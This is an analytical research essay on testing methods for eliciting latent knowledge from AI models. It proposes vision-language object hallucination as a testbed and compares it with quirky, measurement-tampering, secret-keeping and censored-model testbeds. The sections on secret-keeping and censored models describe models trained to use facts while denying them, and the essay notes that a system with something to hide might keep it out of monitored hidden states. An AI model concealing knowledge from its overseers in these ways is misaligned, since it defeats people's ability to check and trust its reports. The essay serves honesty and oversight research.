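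A probe can learn a property of the photograph even though that property is the same whether "Yes" or "No" follows. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that the model represents combinations of photograph and answer, so that "Yes" after a picture of a kitchen differs from "Yes" after a picture of a street. Suppose that half the photographs show kitchens and half show streets, and that the "Yes" state minus the "No" state is d + k for kitchens and d − k for streets. Subtracting the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from each "No" state, removes d from the difference and leaves k for kitchens and −k for streets. A probe along k can then give opposite outputs for "Yes" and "No", as the loss requires, while it sorts kitchens from streets.

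A method that uses no labels could also pick out the object's size, how common its name is, how well it fits the scene or any traces of editing, instead of whether the object is present. In captions, the method could pick out the position of the word. It could also pick out what a person would say about the photograph.

The most troublesome candidate may be the answer the model was about to give. If the model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", that difference has exactly the structure that the loss rewards, and a probe that detected it would repeat every hallucination. This is less of a problem for a model with extreme yes-bias. If the model favors "Yes" equally strongly for every photograph, the effect is part of the average difference between the two states, and subtracting the averages removes it. Subtraction doesn't remove it when the model's answers vary from photograph to photograph.

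### Two repairs

Laurito and colleagues try to remove competing features before training the probe. They average the two hidden states in each pair and group similar averages into clusters. Within each cluster, they subtract the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from the "No" states. If one cluster contains kitchens and the other streets, this removes k as well as d. The method raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77 on film reviews with distracting words added, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the model's knowledge from its simulation of what someone else knows.

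Cluster normalisation could also backfire on photographs. A lamp is visible in the photograph whichever answer follows, so the method might put photographs with lamps in one cluster and those without in another. "Yes" would then always be true in the first cluster and false in the second. Subtracting each cluster's averages would remove the signal the probe is supposed to find.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, change how the method searches. They found that the confidence term draws CCS towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, whether or not these have anything to do with truth. Their alternative compares the variation that remains when the two states in a pair are added together with the variation that was there before. If a and b are the positions of the "Yes" and "No" states along some direction, it looks for the direction that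 minimises

sum over pairs of [(a + b)² − (a² + b²)] = 2 × sum over pairs of a · b

This is most negative when a and b are large and have opposite signs. Finding the direction is an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly, so the result, unlike that of CCS, does not depend on a random starting point. On one collection of statements, CCS's accuracy ranged from 48% to 94% over 30 random starts, while the new method scored 89%.

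The same calculation gives a ranked list of further directions. On a set of questions about causes and effects, the top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem identified what the first direction represented by reading the examples with the most extreme scores, and one could inspect photographs in the same way. However, they needed the correct answers to show that the second direction was better. Without labels, the method gives a shortlist of directions and some idea of what they represent, but it doesn't show which one represents truth.

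Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods on text and found none reliable. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, the results of nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than whether they were true. Combining several probes, or adding a second training objective with easy labelled examples, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation in a smaller set of experiments and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

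Two of their other tests are relevant to photographs. In the first, CCS did much worse on maths solutions when all its training examples were correct than when half were. Surprisingly, it did as well or better when they were all incorrect. Training examples about photographs could also be unbalanced, because most kinds of object are absent from most photographs. In the second test, the methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths. They might be just as confident about whether there is a lamp in a corner too dark to see.

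*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) proposes a different method, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The paper also includes a task designed to make the method fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. The presence of an object in a photograph is probably a prominent enough feature for such methods to work, but a bicycle's missing handlebar may not be.

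Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method could fail unnoticed, because the people who need it have no labels to check it against. With photographs, researchers could detect such a failure by checking which objects are in the image.

### Asking the model again

The nearest existing experiment is in *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), which describes a system for correcting captions. The system relies partly on self-asking, in which the model receives only the image and a question such as "Is there a handbag in this image?"

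Asking the model whether an object is in the image works well. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B each denied 62% of the objects they had hallucinated in captions of COCO photographs. On AMBER, another annotated collection, they denied 58% and 44% respectively. The probability of "yes" separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. The caption detectors that Chen and colleagues tested averaged only 0.70 to 0.81, though on partly different models and captions.

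The models often write that an object is there and deny it when asked. The preceding caption text seems to explain only some of these errors, since only 14% to 24% of the denied hallucinations changed to "yes" when Wang and Lai put the caption back before the question. The difference may have more to do with the task. Writing a caption requires a plausible next word, and only the direct question requires a decision about whether a handbag is present.

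CLOSE also has a scorer, a linear probe that learns without labels from four signals:

- how little the hidden state at the word changes when a grey image replaces the photograph
- how much that state differs from the most similar states at other object words
- how far the hidden states have moved away from those of the visual tokens since the caption began
- how undecided the logit lens is in a late layer just before the word.

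The system ranks the words on each signal and adds up the ranks. It provisionally labels the most suspicious 12.5% as hallucinated and the least suspicious half as real, trains the probe on these labels, then uses the probe's scores to revise them. It repeats this ten times. 100 to 200 unlabelled photographs are enough to start.

The scorer's AUROC was 90% to 94% of that of a probe trained with real labels. These percentages slightly overstate its performance, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. For LLaVA, the labelled probe's AUROC was 0.919, and 94% of that would be about 0.86, which is 87% of the way from guessing to the labelled probe.

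Wang and Lai did use labels to choose which layers to read, but their results suggest that this made little difference. Placing the scorer anywhere in the middle fifth of the network lowered the full system's AUROC by at most 0.004. A more important reservation is that the four signals come from years of research on hallucinations that people had already identified, and nobody has a comparable list of signs for an unknown kind of theft.

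Some of the signals also respond to things other than hallucination. In LLaVA, the third mostly measures how late in the caption a word appears. On AMBER, rare kinds of object made up 5% to 8% of all mentions but 29% to 50% of the mentions that the second signal marked as most suspicious, and more than half of these rare objects were actually in the image. Adding the signals together reduced this problem but did not remove it. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in text, where the interfering feature was the word "Banana" or "Shed" rather than rarity.

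Combining the scorer with self-asking gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. Across four models and two collections, this was 0.005 to 0.023 higher than self-asking alone, and two of the eight gains could be due to chance. Even real labels don't seem to help much. On Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of COCO photographs, a labelled probe at the scorer's layer reached 0.929, while self-asking reached 0.941. For LLaVA, the probe averaged 0.919 over the two collections and self-asking about 0.916. Over all the objects in these captions, then, a linear probe does about as well as asking the model properly.

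### The errors that questioning leaves

A test of elicitation methods should therefore focus on the hallucinations that the model affirms when asked again. In CLOSE, these made up 38% to 56% of all hallucinations. The scorer ranked 68% to 82% of them among the most suspicious 35% of objects, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model affirmed. So the hidden states seem to contain information about these errors that the model's answer doesn't.

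A fair test compares hallucinated and real objects about which the model is equally confident. Otherwise, a higher cut-off for "yes" might catch many of the errors. For LLaVA, Wang and Lai grouped objects with a similar probability of "yes". Within these groups, self-asking had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77, and adding the hidden states raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86. The practical benefit was small. When both methods rejected the same number of objects, the combined system let through 22 fewer hallucinations than self-asking on 1,000 COCO photographs, summed over four models.

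Label errors are a serious problem in a test set like this, because an object that the model affirms twice is more likely to be in the photograph. CHAIR's word matching counts the colour orange as the fruit and "seated" as a mention of a seat. Such mistakes accounted for 127 of the 440 hallucinations CHAIR found in Qwen3-VL-8B's original captions. After CLOSE had rejected about 35% of the objects, 137 supposed hallucinations remained, and 123 of them were such mistakes. People would have to check every item in the hard test set against both the photograph and the caption.

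Selecting errors by the answer to one question also puts that question at a disadvantage. Any other imperfect measure will tend to look better on those items, even the same question in different words. For example, all 39 photographs without lamps in *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* would enter the hard set, yet LLaVA answered almost perfectly when given a forced choice, which requires no access to hidden states.

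### A full test

Nobody seems to have fully tested label-free elicitation on object hallucination, or to have explicitly proposed hallucination as an ELK testbed. *JailBound* (2025) applied CCS to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and described this as eliciting latent knowledge, but it used pairs from a safety classification task, not questions about whether objects were present.

1. Collect paired images with and without an object, some edited and some simply photographed twice. Where there are edits, cross the pictures and questions as in the bicycle example, so that traces of editing can't give the answer away. *DASH* (2025) could supply unedited material for the hard set, since it found about 950,000 real images that lead models to hallucinate objects, covering 380 kinds of object.
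2. Question the model in several ways and keep the absent objects that it still affirms. Match them with present objects that it affirms equally confidently, and have people check all the labels.
3. Train CCS, its two repairs and a scorer like the one in CLOSE on unlabelled images of some kinds of object. Someone else should hold the labels until the researchers have fixed the layer, the direction that counts as "true" and every other setting.
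4. Test the resulting probes on kinds of object that were not in the training images.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Someone has to know which images contain the object to build a training set in which exactly half of them do, so such a set is already partly labelled. The test should therefore also use training sets with other proportions, including the natural one, in which most objects are absent.

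The fourth step has a precedent that used labels. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a caption matched an image, using two thirds of the classes, and tested them on the rest. In the middle layers, the probes did as well on new classes as on familiar ones, and their accuracy on new classes fell slightly towards the last layers. It is unknown whether a label-free method would find the signal these probes used, or whether that signal would still work on errors that the model affirms.

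The baselines matter as much as the methods:

| Baseline | What a method can claim if it does better |
|---|---|
| Self-asking in several wordings | It finds information that direct questions don't bring out |
| Forced choice, including two absent objects and "neither" | The yes/no format is not the only obstacle |
| The same text with no image or a grey one | It uses the picture |
| Token position, for captions | It does more than flag late words |
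| A random direction, and the direction in which the pairs differ most | The training objective contributes something |

Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that taking the direction in which the contrast pairs differ most works 97% to 98% as well as CCS. This suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss.

The result to report is the share of the gap that a method recovers on the hard set:

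share = (A_free − A_ask) / (A_label − A_ask)

Here A_free is the AUROC of the label-free method, A_ask is that of the best way of questioning the model, and A_label is that of a probe trained with labels. If these were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, the method would have recovered half the gap. The result depends heavily on the choice of A_ask. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, with accuracy in place of AUROC, CCS recovered 40% of the gap if A_ask is the accuracy of the models' raw answers, but 24% if it is their accuracy after correcting the cut-off.

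The labelled probe should use activations from the last position of the question, in the final layer as well as earlier ones. In the final layer, a well-trained probe should be at least as accurate as the model's answer. If the labelled probe is no more accurate than the answer even on the hard set, a label-free method has nothing to recover, and the test can't separate good methods from bad ones.

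## Comparison with other testbeds for hidden knowledge

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model that gives false answers even though it seems to know the true ones. Besides object hallucination, they have at least four ways to get such a model. All four use text, and in three of them the researchers created the falsehoods themselves.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow an incorrect rule when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is a regional capital, he says yes if it is the largest city in the region. Applying this method to 12 sets of questions and eight base models produced 96 "quirky" models.

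The main experiment imitates the vault. A probe is trained only on Alice's easy questions, which correspond to the scenes people understand, then tested on whether it finds the right answers to Bob's hard questions, where the model's own output is wrong. The result is again the share of a gap in AUROC that the probe recovers. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The best probe reached 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

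Label-free methods did worse. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This is discouraging because label-free methods are meant to allow training on questions that nobody can answer.

The obvious weakness is that the errors come from fine-tuning and depend on a name. The same fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers for Alice, so it may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in an ordinary model. Bob's answers may not all be false, either. Several of the question sets ask things like "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?", and a model could treat a wrong answer about the city as a right answer about Bob. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise the same doubt about any model trained to err on a trigger.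 Such a model may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

### A vault in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, recreated ARC's vault in code. Each example is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond. The program ends with three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements are positive, for example because a rock of the same hardness has replaced it and code has overwritten the functions that report shine and contents.

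The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97. They then looked for ways to tell whether the diamond was really there, using only the measurements and a set of simple programs known to contain no tampering. One technique relies on tampering that is clumsy enough to make the measurements disagree. Disagreement probably means that something has interfered with them, so a probe can learn to recognize interference from these cases without anyone knowing where the diamond is.

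Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the Python programs. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these techniques performed close to a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that they came nowhere near it. The technique based on disagreement did best on a second dataset, in which an AI character sometimes fakes its company's profits, but was still far from perfect. No technique closed much of the gap on a dataset about whether computer functions work correctly.

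The measurement tampering testbed is the closest to the original problem. The model's success at predicting faked measurements is some evidence, independent of any probe, that it has registered the tampering. But the researchers wrote the tampering code by hand, so no AI did the tampering. Roger and colleagues call one of their other datasets "very artificial and convoluted". In the stories about profits, the truth labels are GPT-4's opinions of whether the character would succeed.

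### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but claims not to know the user's gender.

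The researchers tested whether the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the secret. For example, a model with a secret word had to choose any word and give hints about it, and was expected to keep choosing the secret word. The models did about as well on these tasks as ordinary models with the secret written in their prompts.

A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. The best ones used only the secret-keeping model's inputs and outputs, and succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Techniques that read the model's internals, including the logit lens, helped less. Cywiński and colleagues give a reason that may also apply to hallucination. A model can refuse to answer without representing the secret internally, in which case the secret can't be read from its hidden states. A VLM could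 likewise say "yes" without computing whether there is a lamp.

An implanted secret can easily mislead researchers. In an earlier draft of the study, training on a small set of examples had biased the secret-word models' hidden states towards the secret, so techniques that read those states looked unrealistically good. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. They also acknowledge that a person might extract the secrets through longer conversation, and that a secret learned in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network.

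### Censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses models that Chinese developers trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models given secrets by researchers. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or make false claims about them. The researchers wrote 960 questions with the help of a language model, kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the test. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a close relative of the VLM in *MissingBench-Verified*, but only on text.

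The models have much of the information they leave out. Over ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the relevant facts. After training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have been in the model already.

Detecting the false answers was surprisingly easy. The researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The censored models did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model used as the upper bound. Linear probes did about as well as this method for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but worse for Qwen3-32B. However, when asked whether it had just said anything inaccurate, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

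The result resembles the one for captions, where self-asking did about as well as a labelled probe. But the test was easier than real use would be, because Casademunt and colleagues left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed. No technique eliminated all the false answers. The labels are less certain than they would be for photographs, since GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts and another model checked them.

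What the censored models know is also debatable. Their training text presumably contains both the Chinese government's account of these events and other accounts. A model could have learned what each side says without treating either account as true, and honesty training might only change which account it repeats. Object hallucination avoids this problem because there is no official account of whether a bicycle in a photograph has a handlebar.

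### The testbeds side by side

| Testbed | Can researchers check the fact? | Can they check that the model knows it? | Did the error arise naturally? | Does anything reward the false report? | Is plain questioning enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Yes | Yes, the model answers correctly for Alice | No, it comes from fine-tuning | Yes, training on Bob's answers | Yes, after changing the name in the prompt |
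| Measurement tampering | Yes for code, less surely for stories | Partly, from accurate predictions of the measurements | No, researchers wrote the tampering | Yes, training to match the measurements | Not tested |
| Secret-keeping models | Yes, researchers chose it | Yes, the model uses it in other tasks | No, it comes from fine-tuning | Yes, training to deny the secret | Not if direct, but indirect prompting often works |
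| Censored models | Mostly, with other models as judges | Mostly, from what the model says under other conditions | Partly, since developers trained the censorship for their own reasons | Yes, censorship training | Nearly, for judging answers |
| Object hallucination | Yes, by looking | Sometimes, from answers to other questions, and otherwise only from probes | Yes | Not on purpose, though guessing often gives the right answer | Often, but not for errors the model repeats |

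Researchers can be surest of what a model knows when they trained that knowledge into it, but the model's errors are then the least natural. Object hallucinations are more natural errors, but it is harder to be sure that the model knows the object is absent.

### The case for hallucination

The ground truth for a photograph is easy to establish and nearly exact, because anyone can see at a glance that a bicycle has no handlebar. To collect the facts for the censored models, by contrast, Casademunt and colleagues had one model answer each question 20 times, broke the answers into single facts, and had another model verify them. Running all nine models once on the edited photographs in *MissingBench-Verified* and their originals cost about $18. The photographs cover parts with 387 different names, so a method can't do well by learning about only a few.

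Changing "Alice" to "Bob" in a quirky model's prompt changes the model's answer but not the truth. Pairs of photographs also vary the truth, since removing a handlebar from a picture changes the correct answer, often without changing the model's answer. If an internal signal changes when the model's answer doesn't, it can't be just a copy of that answer. The signal could still be detecting traces of the edit, but asking the same set of questions about every picture can control for this.

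Object hallucinations also lack the traces of special training that made the early secret-word models too easy to read. Asking about an object in a photograph, such as a handlebar, doesn't require the model to play a role, which avoids another problem that Smith and colleagues describe. Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a fictional situation, such as guarding secret documents and answering a president's questions about a possible breach. A model that recognises the fiction may be playing along without trying to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts like this from an honesty benchmark and asked who had probably written them, it often named an AI safety researcher.

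Finally, object hallucination is a current problem, and anyone can study it by downloading Qwen3-VL-8B and reading its hidden states. This model makes the same kind of error as nine models released in 2026, which missed between 30% and 60% of the removed parts. A working method would immediately help people who rely on VLMs for inspections. Smith and colleagues, who doubt most existing tests of deception detectors, think it is worthwhile to study misleading behaviour that arises by itself in current models, even when it is not strategic. They argue that such behaviour, when clearly specified, is a target that is hard to fake.

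### The case against

A hallucinating model isn't concealing anything. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in others to achieve some outcome, and they explicitly exclude hallucination. They also distinguish levels of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Quirky models are probably most like the dog. A VLM that reports a handlebar missing from the image hardly fits any of these descriptions, because as far as anyone knows its answer has nothing to do with misleading people.

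This counts heavily against using hallucination to test deception detectors, but less against using it for ELK. Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about objective facts, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. A human simulator need not intend to deceive anyone either. Still, concealment could make elicitation harder. A system with something to hide might deny it however the question is worded, or learn to keep it out of the hidden states that people monitor. A hallucinating VLM has no reason to do either, so success on hallucination would show how well a method works when the model isn't concealing anything.

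People can also see whether a photograph contains a lamp, so the answer isn't latent for anyone who looks. Friedl and colleagues point out that "latent" has to mean hidden from whoever is asking. Their example is Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It was latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846.

To some extent, every testbed has this problem. Mallen and colleagues note that researchers couldn't measure progress in experiments on questions that experts can't answer. The usual solution is to give researchers the answers but withhold them from the method. That works for photographs too, but it leaves out an important part of ELK. In the vault example, people's labels are wrong in the cases that matter, whereas people nearly always label ordinary photographs correctly.

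The most serious objection is that the model may not know its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine failure: the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B answers correctly for 97% of the original photographs, so it presumably understands questions about handlebars, and the answer "clearly visible" is unambiguously wrong when someone has removed the handlebar. The third requirement is much harder to establish.

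If a model answers a reworded question correctly, it probably had the information, but no probe was needed to elicit it. If it answers incorrectly under every wording, the main evidence that it has the information comes from a probe. Veikherman and colleagues, for example, use a probe to estimate that most errors involve encoded evidence. It is circular to use a probe to establish that the knowledge exists and then credit other probes with eliciting it. Secret-keeping models don't have this problem, because their hints show that they know the word.

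In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues say they think a model most likely knows that its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event didn't occur. Removing a bicycle's handlebar has observable consequences, such as exposing the wall behind it. Researchers could ask a model that says the handlebar is there what is visible at that spot, or whether someone could steer the bicycle. If the model describes the wall and says that nobody could steer, but still reports a handlebar however the direct question is worded, then it is using a fact that it denies. That would be evidence, obtained without a probe, that the model knows the handlebar is missing. It is unknown how many hallucinations would pass such a test, and those that failed might simply be mistakes.

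Success on photographs may also not carry over to deliberate deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) warns that earlier honesty benchmarks often confuse a lack of knowledge with active deception. It also notes that baseline detectors often failed to transfer between the different kinds of language-model lies collected in Liars' Bench, particularly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. If detectors don't generalise from one kind of lie to another, there is little reason to expect them to generalise from object hallucinations to lies. In 2025, Smith and colleagues argued that nobody could test whether detectors generalise to strategic deception because there were no examples that researchers could confidently label as such, but they didn't claim that generalisation would fail.

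A method's failure on object hallucination could be more informative than its success. A method meant to detect what a model represents as true should work whether or not the model is lying. If it can't distinguish present objects from absent ones when a probe trained on labels can, it would be hard to trust in the vault scenario. This doesn't apply to a detector of deceptive intent, which should not flag a model that is merely mistaken.

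### Scene guessers and human simulators

Some hallucinations seem to come from what a scene usually contains. A VLM that reports a handlebar because bicycles normally have one is ignoring part of the picture, much as the human simulator ignores the predictor's information about the diamond. A scene guesser is a reporter that gives the most likely answer based on the rest of the scene. The table shows how far the analogy holds by comparing the scene guesser's answers about whether the object is there with those of the two reporters in ARC's story.

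| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Scene guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle with a handlebar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycle without a handlebar | No | No | Yes |
| Bicycle without a handlebar, human sees only the back half | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elephant in a kitchen | Yes | Yes | No |

The analogy holds in the first row, the most common situation in training. All three reporters give the right answer there, so training on ordinary examples doesn't favor the direct translator. The scene guesser and the human simulator also fail in a similar way. Both report something that usually matches the state of the world instead of the state itself, so both are wrong when the two differ.

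They differ in the second row, where a person can see that the handlebar is missing. If q is the share of training examples in which the scene guesser is wrong, and L is the average penalty for a wrong answer, then

extra loss of the scene guesser = q · L

extra loss of the human simulator = 0

Both are relative to a direct translator, assuming that people label every training example correctly. Developers can raise q by adding photographs of incomplete objects, and a large enough q will make the scene guesser a poor solution. For instance, unsupported answers became much rarer when Ahmed and colleagues added blank and unrelated images to the training data. But adding examples that people label correctly doesn't make the human simulator a worse solution. This is the main reason ELK is hard, and it doesn't apply to hallucination.

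In object hallucination, a penalty on complicated reporters could favour a reporter that guesses from the scene, whereas ARC could hope the penalty would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Guessing only requires knowing which objects usually appear together, which may well be simpler than checking the image for a particular object, such as a handlebar.

The search for good-looking videos in the vault also tends to find exactly the scenes that fool the human. No similar search favors bicycles without handlebars, so they appear in photographs only as often as people happen to photograph them.

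Not all hallucinations are guesses based on the scene. LLaVA said there was a lamp in a photograph of a Dalmatian on a grassy field, though nothing in the scene suggested one. The question may have suggested it, since people who ask about a lamp often have some reason to think there is one. A model that answered "yes" for that reason would be closer to a human simulator, because it would be reporting what the person asking seems to believe. Researchers could test this by stating the user's belief in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes with it. This explanation can't cover every case, because some models list missing parts that nobody has mentioned.

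The third row of the table shows how to make the analogy much closer. Someone who sees only the back half of a bicycle will assume that the front has a handlebar, so a human simulator gives the same answer as a scene guesser. Researchers could have people label cropped photographs, then train a VLM on the complete photographs with those labels. The training set would include only photographs whose crops didn't mislead the labellers, so its labels would all be correct, as in the easy scenes of the vault. The test set would include only photographs with misleading crops, such as one of a bicycle with no handlebar. The missing handlebar would be latent for the labellers, in Friedl and colleagues' sense, but visible to the model and to the researchers who score the result.

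If the model learned to report what its labellers would have assumed, an elicitation method would have to recover what the complete photograph shows. The experiment would lose one of hallucination's main advantages, because the false reports would come from the researchers' choice of labels. But unlike Bob's arithmetic errors, these reports would be mistakes that real people make when they can't see everything.
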